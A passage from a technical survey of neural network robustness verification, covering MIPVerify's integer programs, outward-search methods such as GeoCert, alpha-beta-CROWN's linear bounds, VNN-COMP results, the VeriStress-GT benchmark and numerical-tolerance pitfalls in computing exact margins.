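With many layers, finding l and u is a problem in itself, and MIPVerify uses two methods for it. Interval arithmetic takes the range of every unit in the previous layer and adds up the worst cases. This is very fast, but it treats the units as if they varied independently. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, and two units in the first layer output x + 2 and x + 1, their ranges are 1 to 3 and 0 to 2. If a unit in the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the result is always 1, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 3, so the unit looks unstable.

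Linear programming finds tighter limits on z by minimising or maximising it subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. Each limit needs its own linear program, so a ReLU can need up to two.

To save time, MIPVerify tightens limits in stages. It first computes limits with interval arithmetic, then runs a linear program only for units whose interval still includes zero. The other units are provably active or inactive, so more precise limits would not change the mixed-integer program. In the first layer, MIPVerify uses only interval arithmetic, which is exact there because the pixels vary independently.

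The same idea removes rival classes. If a rival's highest possible logit in the region is below another class's lowest possible logit, the rival cannot have the highest logit there. In a margin problem, the region can be the ball around the input whose radius is the distance to a known tie.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much each of these steps helps by removing one at a time. They checked whether any l-infinity change of up to 0.1 alters the prediction for an MNIST image. The network has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, with 4,804 ReLUs in all.

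| Version | Seconds computing limits | Seconds solving | Total | Mean cases searched | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Limits computed for all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.5% |
| One number M in place of l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3.0% |

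In the third row, MIPVerify computed the limits without using the radius of 0.1 and imposed it only afterwards. This made the limits loose, and solving took about 700 times as long. The total excludes 3,593 seconds of preparation, which is needed only once because limits that hold for all valid images can be reused for each one. In the last row, most of the extra time was spent computing the limits. Loose limits in one layer loosen those in the next, so the error from a weak description of the ReLU probably compounds with depth.

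The choice of solver makes less difference. On the same task, the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 18.9 and 35.8 seconds, compared with 3.5 for Gurobi, and GLPK timed out on almost 4% of images.

### Margins of small networks

Tjeng and colleagues computed pairwise margins for 100 MNIST test images on ordinary networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, and every run finished. In the l-infinity norm, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from an earlier paper by other researchers, so the machines may have differed, but hardware would not account for a gap that large.

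Exact margins also made it possible to assess verifiers that give only lower bounds. The best certified lower bound on the l-infinity margin was less than half the true value, so a network that withstands every change up to 0.1 might be certified only for changes smaller than 0.05. The gap was wider for the deeper network, and these networks are tiny by practical standards.

### Checks at one radius

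Most of MIPVerify's best-known results show whether any change within a fixed radius can alter the prediction for an image, not how large the image's margin is. The adversarial error is the fraction of test images that the network already misclassifies or for which such a change exists.

For the 4,804-ReLU network, the adversarial error at radius 0.1 is exactly 4.38%. Before MIPVerify, the best available bounds were a lower bound of 4.11%, from a strong iterative attack, and an upper bound of 5.82%, from an incomplete verifier. Checking all 10,000 test images took about 10 hours on 8 CPUs, a mean of 3.52 seconds per image.

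The exact answers also show where attacks fail. For a network that Tjeng and colleagues trained and tested at radius 0.4, the attack found adversarial examples for 39.22% of images, but 48.98% have them, so it missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. The misses were concentrated among images whose margin was only slightly below the radius, where few starting points lead the attack to an adversarial example. For the same reason, estimating margins by repeating such an attack at different radii will tend to overestimate them.

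The largest network in these tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier, has 107,496 ReLUs. At radius 8/255, MIPVerify left 0.31% of the images undecided and took 15 seconds per image on average. This was far beyond what other complete verifiers could handle, but the network had been trained to be easier to verify, and it classified only 27% of unaltered test images correctly.

### Why identical architectures differ in cost

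A network with 4,804 ReLUs took 3.52 seconds per image after training to minimise a linear-relaxation bound on the worst-case loss, while the same architecture took 135.74 seconds after ordinary adversarial training. The table includes three other MNIST networks, all at radius 0.1.

| Training method | ReLUs | Mean unstable ReLUs | Mean classes ruled out | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-relaxation bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 |
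| Adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 |
| Linear-relaxation bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 |
| Adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 |
| Semidefinite-relaxation bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 |

The total number of ReLUs predicts verification time poorly. The slowest network to verify has 500 ReLUs, while one with 48,064 was verified almost seven times as fast. The two networks have about the same number of unstable ReLUs, but MIPVerify ruled out about seven classes before the search on the larger network and none on the smaller one. Tjeng and colleagues found that verification time correlates with the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of classes not ruled out before the search.

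A few images are also much harder than the mean times suggest. On the slower of the two 4,804-ReLU networks, at least half the images needed no branching, but 5% needed more than 3,500 cases and one needed 50,360. MIPVerify had a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, which left about 3% of the images undecided, so the mean of 135.74 seconds understates the time needed to decide them all. On the faster network, more than 95% of images needed no branching.

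Training can deliberately reduce the number of unstable ReLUs. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, started from an adversarially trained MNIST network. With an hour per image, MIPVerify proved 19% of the first 100 test images robust at radius 0.1. Adding an l1 penalty on the weights during training, then setting the smallest weights to zero, let MIPVerify prove 89% of the whole test set robust with a limit of two minutes per image. Average test accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. Sparse weights help because the linear programs contain fewer terms.

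They then added a penalty on instability, equal to −tanh(1 + u·l) for each ReLU, where u and l are the upper and lower limits from interval arithmetic. If both limits have the same sign, the product is positive and the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. If zero lies well inside the range, the product is strongly negative and the penalty approaches 1. The penalty made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster. At radius 0.1, the mean time fell to 0.49 seconds and MIPVerify proved 94.3% of the images robust.

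Sparsity may also explain why Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network was easier to verify than their ordinary one, a question they left open. Xiao and colleagues observed that adversarial training by itself makes weights sparser. Tjeng and colleagues suggest a second reason, that training a network to give the same answer throughout a ball favors ReLUs that are stable there. Neither group tested its explanation on Carlini and colleagues' networks.

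Retraining doesn't help someone who needs the margins of an existing model, because it produces a different classifier with different margins. The penalty also targets one radius, so ReLUs that are stable within 0.1 may be unstable within the larger ball that contains the nearest point where the two classes tie.

### Minimising without a radius

Checking a radius of 0.1 fixes the search region before the solver starts, but margin minimisation does not, because the solver has yet to find the margin. If the region is the set of all valid images, the limits are as loose as in the third row of the removal experiment, where solving took 700 times as long.

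*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) tests the standard mixed-integer program on two tasks, using an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and a limit of one hour per problem. The program solved 38 of 100 problems when the task was to find the largest lead a rival class could gain within an l1 distance of 5, but only 7 when the task was to find the l1 margin. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the first task used random rivals and the second used the runner-up class. Tsay and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the margin task to its unbounded search region, and they could test only small MNIST networks on it.

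A good attack can shorten the proof considerably by shrinking the region the solver has to consider. The nearest tie is no farther away than any adversarial example, so the solver only needs to compute l and u over the ball with that radius. In the one-ReLU example, an attack that ends at x = 2 gives r = 2, which doesn't improve the relaxation. An attack that finds x = −1 gives r = 1, and the first linear program then proves the margin.

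Tjeng and colleagues note that a binary search over checks at fixed radii also yields the margin. Each check has tight limits, but as with Reluplex, each starts from scratch.

### Searching outwards from the input

GeoCert (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019, *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*) needs no radius because it searches outwards from the input. A ReLU network divides the input space into pieces and is linear on each one. Neighbouring pieces meet at a flat face, where one ReLU switches on or off. GeoCert keeps a list of these faces ordered by distance from the input.

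1. Find the piece that contains the input, and compute the distance to each of its faces. Include the places within the piece where the predicted class ties with a rival.
2. Take the nearest entry off the list.
3. If it is a tie, stop. Its distance is the margin.
4. Otherwise, cross that face into the next piece, add its faces and ties to the list, and return to step 2.

In the one-ReLU network, the piece that contains x = 0 covers x ≥ −0.5. The list starts with the switch at −0.5, at distance 0.5, and the tie at 2, at distance 2. GeoCert takes the switch first and crosses into the left-hand piece, which has a tie at −1. That tie is now the nearest entry, so GeoCert returns a margin of 1 without taking the tie at 2 off the list.

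GeoCert computes the distance to a face by solving a linear program for l-infinity and l1, or a quadratic program for l2, with no binary variables. The distances it takes off its list never decrease, so each is a proven lower bound on the margin, and a search that runs out of time still returns one. But GeoCert must visit every piece that touches the ball whose radius is the distance to the nearest tie, and there may be a great many.

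Jordan and colleagues reduce that number using the network's steepest possible slope. If the logit gap is g at some point and can change by at most L per unit of distance, no tie lies closer than g/L to that point. Adding g/L to each face's distance moves faces with a large gap down the list. At the input, g/L is also a lower bound on the margin, available before the search starts. In the one-ReLU network, the gap at x = 0 is 1 and the steepest slope is 2.5, so the margin is at least 0.4.

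The GeoCert experiments used networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with 128 random images per network. The table compares GeoCert with MIPVerify's integer program and with Fast-Lip, an incomplete verifier that uses only the slope bound. GeoCert and MIPVerify, the two complete methods, found the same mean margins.

| Network | Norm | Mean margin | Fast-Lip's lower bound | GeoCert, seconds | Integer program, seconds |
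|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ReLUs | l-infinity | 0.191 | 0.136 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 40 ReLUs | l-infinity | 0.187 | 0.132 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 70 ReLUs | l2 | 1.555 | 1.289 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 40 ReLUs | l2 | 1.607 | 1.319 | 21.9 | 5.8 |

The integer program was faster every time. GeoCert took longer on the network with 40 ReLUs than on the one with 70, possibly because the first layer of the 70-ReLU network has only 10 units, so the network responds to only 10 directions in the input. Jordan and colleagues also report that GeoCert's l2 distances were on average 31.6% shorter than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack. A gap of that size means the attack overstates the margin by nearly half, on networks where one might expect it to do well.

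GeoCert did better when neither method had time to finish. On a network with three layers of 20 ReLUs and a limit of five minutes, it gave the higher l2 lower bound in every case examined. For five random images, its bounds ranged from 1.36 to 2.50, while the integer program's were 1 or 2. However, Jordan and colleagues ran the integer program only at radii 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so it could not report a bound between those values. It may have been able to prove bounds closer to GeoCert's. Five minutes of GeoCert also gave bounds 3% to 28% higher than those from Fast-Lip, which takes about a hundredth of a second.

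*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, which reduces the computation needed for the outward search. The first layer's ReLUs divide the input space into cells with straight boundaries, and each later layer divides those cells further. GeoCert ignores this nesting, whereas LayerCert first moves between the large first-layer cells, then explores the smaller cells inside them in order of distance. Under certain conditions, LayerCert provably solves fewer and smaller convex programs than GeoCert. It can also apply a fast lower-bounding method to a large cell and, if the bound shows that no tie lies there, discard all the cells inside it. In the paper's experiments, LayerCert consistently beat GeoCert in its plain distance-ordered form, but was not compared with branch-and-bound verifiers such as MIPVerify.

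### Other ways to write the program

MIPVerify's triangle is the tightest relaxation of a ReLU when we know only the range of z. But z is a sum of several inputs, and knowing their individual ranges can tighten the relaxation further. Take a unit that computes max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Then z lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper bound is (x_1 + x_2)/2. At x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0, the true output is 0 but the upper bound is 0.5. The output can never exceed either input, so we could also require y ≤ x_1 and y ≤ x_2, which would lower the bound at that point to 0.

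The tightest description of this kind needs either an extra variable for each of a unit's inputs or a number of inequalities that doubles with each input. Its relaxations are stronger, but each takes so long to solve that the search may be slower overall. Tsay and colleagues compromise by dividing each unit's inputs into a few groups and treating each group's sum as one input. Using one group gives the standard program, and using one group per input gives the tightest version. They put inputs with similar weights in the same group.

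They tested this on the l1 margin between the predicted class and the runner-up, with one hour per problem.

| Hidden layers | Solved by the standard program | Solved with two groups | Solved with four groups | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 50 | 52 | 93 | 89 | 6.51 |
| 2 layers of 75 | 16 | 37 | 31 | 4.41 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 2.73 |

Two groups did better than four on every network, so a tighter relaxation did not always make up for the larger program. On the smallest network, two groups cut the mean time from 675 to 151 seconds. The mean margins cover only problems that all three versions solved. They probably shrink down the table because, on the larger networks, only problems for images with a nearby tie could be solved. Even with two groups, doubling the number of ReLUs from 100 to 200 cut the number of solved problems from 93 to 13.

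FormuEvo (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for better integer programs. It uses a language model to write alternative versions of a program, runs them in Gurobi, and feeds the solver's statistics back to the model to guide the next versions. One of its seven test problems is the l1 margin to a chosen rival class. FormuEvo developed its program on networks with 80 ReLUs, then tested it on 100 problems for networks with 40 inputs, 160 ReLUs and 20 classes, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem on a single processor thread.

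The geometric mean time, which reduces the influence of very slow problems, fell from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds, and the number of problems solved rose from 71 to 86. EvoCut, an earlier method that has a language model add constraints to an existing program, averaged 67.6 seconds and solved 73 problems.

The baseline explains much of this result. Yuan and colleagues attribute their standard program to Tjeng and colleagues, but it uses one number M for each ReLU, computed by interval arithmetic over all valid inputs. The evolved program replaces M with separate limits l and u, which MIPVerify has used from the start. The other main difference is that it splits each feature's change into an increase and a decrease. FormuEvo therefore rediscovered a known improvement without human help, and the factor of three is a fair measure of how much that improvement helps on these networks. Yuan and colleagues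 did not run MIPVerify, so the result doesn't show that the evolved program is faster than the existing tool.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-encodes this type of program for Ising machines, specialised devices that search over binary variables. The method checks fixed radii and does not minimise the distance.

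## VeriStress-GT: testing verifiers on problems whose answer is known

Most verifiers written after MIPVerify check one radius at a time, as Reluplex does, instead of minimising a distance. For each radius, they return either a proof that the prediction cannot change within it or an input where the prediction does change. A margin computed from these answers is reliable only if all of them are right, because a false proof raises the lower bound above the true margin and a false class change brings the upper bound below it. Neither error is visible in the final number, and for most trained networks nobody knows the true margin to compare it with.

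Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, get round this by constructing networks for which they can work out the correct answer without using a verifier. They ran five verifiers on the collection, which they call VeriStress-GT (GT for ground truth). Judging by competition results, alpha-beta-CROWN is the strongest of the five.

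### Linear bounds and alpha-beta-CROWN

MIPVerify solves a linear program for every case it examines. Alpha-beta-CROWN, developed by a group led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, mostly avoids linear programs. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and combines the lines into a single linear bound for the whole network.

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), as in MIPVerify's triangle. The lower line is λz, where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. The triangle has two lower edges and this method keeps only one line, so it gives up some tightness for simpler arithmetic. The calculation starts at the output and works back to the input:

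1. Write the logit gap as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last layer of ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each one that has a negative weight by its upper line. This gives a lower bound on the gap.
3. Substitute the weighted sums that feed those ReLUs, so that the bound becomes a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat until the bound has the form a · x' + b, where x' is the input.
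4. Over an l-infinity ball of radius r around x, the smallest value of this function is a · x + b − r‖a‖, with ‖a‖ measured in the l1 norm.

If that value is positive, no tie lies within r. The limits l and u come from the same calculation, applied to the ReLU's input instead of the logit gap.

A network with one input and one ReLU shows what the "alpha" and "beta" in the name refer to. Let the gap be

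g(x) = 0.1 − 0.5x + max(0, x), for x between −1 and 1.

The lowest value of g(x) is 0.1, at x = 0, so the classes never tie. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line λx gives g(x) ≥ 0.1 + (λ − 0.5)x, whose minimum is 0.1 − |λ − 0.5|. With λ = 0 or λ = 1 the bound is −0.4, which is too low to rule out a tie. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.1, which is exact. Alpha-CROWN adjusts the slopes, one or more per unstable ReLU, by gradient steps to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound holds even if the optimisation stops early, though it may be loose.

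When the best slopes are not enough, the program splits on a ReLU, as MIPVerify does. In the example, the active case has x ≥ 0 and g(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x. Minimising this expression over the whole interval still gives −0.4, at x = −1, which this case excludes. Beta-CROWN accounts for the constraint x ≥ 0 without solving a linear program. It subtracts βx from the bound, for some β ≥ 0. Since x is never negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the bound, so the bound stays valid. The minimum becomes 0.1 − |0.5 − β|, and β = 0.5 gives 0.1 again. β is a multiplier for the split constraint, as λ was for the tie condition in the augmented Lagrangian method, and gradient steps adjust it together with the slopes.

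All of this is matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, report that the library underneath alpha-beta-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass. The limit is usually memory, because the weights and the coefficients of the bounds have to fit on one GPU. The weights of a single hidden layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take about 4 GB. They split the weights across two GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and left the bounds exactly the same. Once branch and bound starts, however, the slopes take up more memory than the weights, and the method does not split the slopes.

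For smaller networks alpha-beta-CROWN also runs a mixed-integer program like MIPVerify's, using its own bounds for l and u.

### What the annual competition shows

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run each verifier on rented machines of equal cost, and the people who propose the problems set a time limit for each. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers then scale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark (a set of related problems) scores 100.

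*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with eight teams, one of which withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each voted for by at least half of the participants, and the extended track had 9. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2.

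In the July 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, eleven teams entered thirteen programs, and there were 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table shows some of the regular-track results. "Incorrect" includes class changes that a program reported without a valid example.

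| Program | Solved, of 3,373 | Share | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately plain baseline that runs a gradient attack, then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, and never splits a ReLU. Its 46% suggests that nearly half of the competition's problems do not need a complete verifier.

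The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

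Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex, which needed hours for some queries on the ACAS Xu networks. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu row, with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The 94% doesn't estimate how often a verifier can decide an arbitrary radius, because the participants propose and vote on the benchmarks, and many teams tune their programs to each one. While preparing a new benchmark, Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on a less selected set of 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, 5% timed out overall, and 14% did on one network. These problems also used one fixed radius per network, whereas a search for a margin would repeatedly test radii close to the boundary, where a proof can tolerate the least looseness in the bounds.

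### Who decides when programs disagree

Under the rules in both competition reports, a program that reports a class change must supply the input where it happens, and a valid example overrides any number of proofs to the contrary. This contradicts Troxell and colleagues, who write that the competition settles disagreements by majority vote. The actual rule is better than a vote, since anyone can check an example by running the network.

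Comparing the programs' answers doesn't expose a false proof when every program misses the counterexample. On the vision transformers in the table, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, against 123 for alpha-beta-CROWN. No program found a class change, so ACT received full marks. Its bounds may suit this type of network better, or some of its 77 extra proofs may be false, and the competition results can't show which. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

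Some of the 2026 benchmarks address this gap. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks, using an approach similar to Katz and colleagues' hardness proof, so the correct answer follows from whether the formula has a solution. Four programs answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple gave all 14 of its incorrect answers on this benchmark. SoundnessBench, proposed by the alpha-beta-CROWN team, contains problems with hidden class changes that ordinary attacks rarely find. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave its only incorrect answer of the competition on SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its incorrect answers there.

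NeuralSAT's other 86 errors all came from a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs, so verifiers can evidently give wrong answers even on small networks.

### Placing a radius just below the margin

Troxell and colleagues wrote nine constructors, programs that generate verification problems of a particular kind. The one closest to the subject of margins produces exact-radius problems:

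1. Take a ReLU network with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 units.
2. For each of the four rival classes, solve an integer program like MIPVerify's for the smallest l-infinity change that brings the rival level with the predicted class.
3. Take the smallest of the four distances. This is the margin, which Troxell and colleagues call the exact robustness radius.
4. Multiply it by a number between 0.5 and 0.9999 and use the result as the test radius.

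The correct verdict is always that no class change exists. A multiplier above 1 produces the opposite verdict.

The multiplier controls how much error a verifier can tolerate. In the one-ReLU network from the first section, the logit gap at the input is 1 and the margin is 1. Within a radius of 0.5 the gap never falls below 0.75, so fairly loose bounds are enough, but within a radius of 0.999 it falls to 0.0025.

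The accuracy of these labels depends on the integer-programming solver's tolerances. Gurobi, for example, stops by default when its best solution is within 0.01% of the proven lower bound, so the true margin may be as small as 0.9999 times the reported one. A test radius of 0.999 times the reported margin is still safely below the true margin, but a radius of 0.9999 times leaves no room for error without tighter solver settings. The method also works only for networks small enough to solve exactly.

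### Paired activations

Other constructors get the answer from a short proof and so have no limit on size. One of them builds the network from pairs of ReLUs. For an input x' near x, the two units of a pair receive

z_1 = γ + w · (x' − x) and z_2 = γ − w · (x' − x),

where w is a list of weights and γ is a positive number. The two always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The network takes the larger output of each pair, and the logit of the predicted class is the smallest of these values over all pairs. Every other logit is zero. The predicted class therefore leads by at least γ at every possible input. The network has no decision boundary at all, and its margin is infinite.

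The proof takes two lines, but a verifier that bounds each ReLU separately can fail to find it. Suppose γ = 0.1 and w · (x' − x) ranges from −1 to 1. Each z then ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so both units are unstable. If the verifier bounds them separately, its bounds may allow both to output zero, which would make the classes tie.

Optimised slopes fix this for a single pair, because a slope of 1 on both units makes w · (x' − x) cancel. Taking the minimum over two pairs makes the bound loose again. The minimum of the two pairs' values, r_1 and r_2, is r_1 − max(0, r_1 − r_2). The ReLU in this formula has a negative weight, so the verifier must use the ReLU's upper linear bound. When r_1 − r_2 ranges from −1 to 1, that bound is up to 0.5 above the true value, and the lower bound on the logit drops from 0.1 to −0.4. Splitting on this ReLU removes the looseness, since the minimum is r_2 in one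 case and r_1 in the other. Troxell and colleagues used up to 128 pairs, which takes 127 such minima.

### Results for five verifiers

Troxell and colleagues generated 225 robust problems and gave each verifier 600 seconds per problem. Besides alpha-beta-CROWN, they ran Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. NeuralSAT records impossible combinations of ReLU states to skip them later. PyRAT and nnenum take a set of inputs and compute, layer by layer, a region that contains all the corresponding outputs. The table shows the number of problems for which each verifier found a proof.

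| Type of problem | Number | Alpha-beta-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Paired activations | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Minimum gap at a corner of the region | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Paired biases, convolutional | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Attention layers, two types | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 17 | 0 |
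| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Two easier types | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 102 |

Many of the zeros occur because the verifier does not support the network's operations. The rows for nnenum add up to 105, three more than the total Troxell and colleagues report.

The exact-radius row is the most relevant to margins. These networks have at most 200 ReLUs, yet alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT each failed to prove 12 of the 31 problems, and even NeuralSAT failed on four. A few months later, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 problems on a network with 138 million parameters. The closeness of the radius to the margin can evidently matter more than the size of the network.

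Troxell and colleagues ran everything on a server with 32 processor cores, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT all used machines with a GPU in the 2026 competition. On the same server, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 15 of 30 problems from an older competition benchmark and Marabou solved 20. The counts therefore probably understate what the GPU-based verifiers can do, and they are weak evidence of which verifier is best. It is unclear how much a GPU would help with the exact-radius problems, because precision is part of what makes them difficult.

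A second weakness of the counts is that all 225 problems are robust, so a program that always printed "robust" would get a perfect score. The test can measure how often a verifier finds a proof and detect false class changes, but it cannot detect false proofs.

Troxell and colleagues also tried to explain the timeouts by measuring features of each problem. Tjeng and colleagues had found that verification time rises with the number of unstable ReLUs. In Troxell and colleagues' tests, the share of unstable ReLUs had little effect on the timeout rate when the logit gap depended on only a few inputs, and a larger effect when it depended on many. On one older benchmark, interval-arithmetic bounds were several orders of magnitude looser on the last 16 problems than on any other.

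### False class changes and a false proof

Three verifiers reported class changes that do not exist: Marabou on five problems, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance and single out test radii of 0.999 times the margin as a cause.

The one-ReLU network shows how this happens. Suppose a verifier accepts a class change once the logit gap is below 0.0001. Within a radius of 0.999, the smallest gap is 0.0025, so the verifier correctly reports no class change. Within 0.99999, the smallest gap is 0.000025, so it reports a class change that isn't there. If both logits were divided by 100 and the tolerance stayed at 0.0001, the verifier would be wrong at 0.999 too.

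Such errors have only a small effect on a computed margin. A false class change at 0.999 of the true distance makes the upper bound on the margin 0.1% too low. These errors matter more in a competition, or wherever a single wrong verdict counts against the verifier.

A separate test, with radii slightly larger than the margin, exposed a more serious error. To prove a radius safe, a verifier must show that no rival class can score as high as the original class within it. In a preliminary step, one popular verifier checked each rival with an integer program but returned only the result for the last one. If an earlier rival could match the original class's score and the last one could not, the verifier wrongly reported a proof of robustness.

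In the three-class example from the first section, class 3 ties with class 1 at l-infinity distance 0.25, and class 2 ties with class 1 at distance 2. A program with this bug that checks class 3 and then class 2 would certify every radius below 2, which is eight times the true margin. The error does not come from rounding, so no safety allowance on the radius would have covered it. Troxell and colleagues withheld the verifier's name for peer review, and its developers have since fixed the bug. It appeared only with a particular order of rivals and setting, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

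### Numerical tolerance and the meaning of "exact"

In principle, a complete verifier reasons about real numbers, but both the verifier and the network run on computers that round them, so small errors can arise in several places.

Integer-programming solvers accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. Gurobi's default tolerance is 10^-6 for an ordinary constraint and 10^-5 for a binary variable. In MIPVerify's encoding of a ReLU, the inequality y ≤ u·a forces the output y to zero when a = 0, where a is a binary variable and u is an upper bound on the ReLU's input. If the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero and u is 1,000, the output can be as high as 0.01 when the unit should be off. Tighter bounds on each ReLU reduce this error and also speed up the search.

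Rounding in the network itself also makes the boundary's position uncertain. Many networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers close to 100 are about 0.000008 apart. Two logits of about 100 that differ by less than half of that may come out equal. If the gap between them changes by 2.5 per unit of distance, as it does near the tie at −1 in the one-ReLU network, the boundary's position is uncertain by at least one or two millionths. Rounding in earlier layers adds to this. Any further digits are meaningful only for the network computed in exact arithmetic.

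Different computers also round differently, and Kaulen and colleagues found examples that changed the prediction on the machine that produced them but not on the machine that checked them. They therefore published two sets of results for 2025, one requiring an exact violation and one allowing a shortfall of 10^-6. Allowing the shortfall validated more examples, so more of the other programs' proofs were counted as errors. NeuralSAT's incorrect answers rose from 5 to 17 and NNV's from 0 to 19, and NNV fell from fifth place to sixth.

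With a tolerance of this kind, two contradictory verdicts can both count as correct. If a rival class only has to score within 10^-6 of the predicted class, a network can be robust under the original condition but not under the relaxed one. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks examples and split valid examples into two groups. Those that satisfy every condition exactly refute other programs' proofs, while those with a valid input but an output that misses by up to 10^-4 earn points without refuting any proof.

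An adversary can search for such cases. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that change the prediction inside a region that a complete verifier had declared safe. The radii to search are those just below the computed margin, where the proof has so little slack that rounding error can exceed it.

Verifiers can guard against rounding errors, though doing so can slow them down. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they do not say so for GPUs. Exact arithmetic would also work, but it is much slower. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and such a check would also have caught the error with the last rival. Until then, "exact to 0.001" is defensible for most certified margins, provided the program has no bugs, but "exact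 to 0.000001" usually is not.

### Polynomial networks

The exact margin can also be found algebraically if every hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power instead of applying a ReLU. Each logit is then a polynomial in the input, and so is the logit gap g. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies the nearest boundary point as a solution of a system of polynomial equations.

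The equations express a geometric fact. In the l2 norm, the shortest line from x to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction from x to the nearest tie x' is parallel to the gradient of the gap there:

x' − x = λ∇g(x') and g(x') = 0,

where λ is an unknown number. With n inputs this gives n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns.

Take a network with two inputs whose two hidden units square their inputs, and let f_1 = 4 and f_2 = x_1² + 4x_2². The classes tie on an ellipse. At the input (1, 0) class 1 leads by 3, and the equations have four solutions:

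- (2, 0), at distance 1
- (−2, 0), at distance 3
- (1.33, 0.75) and (1.33, −0.75), both at distance 0.82

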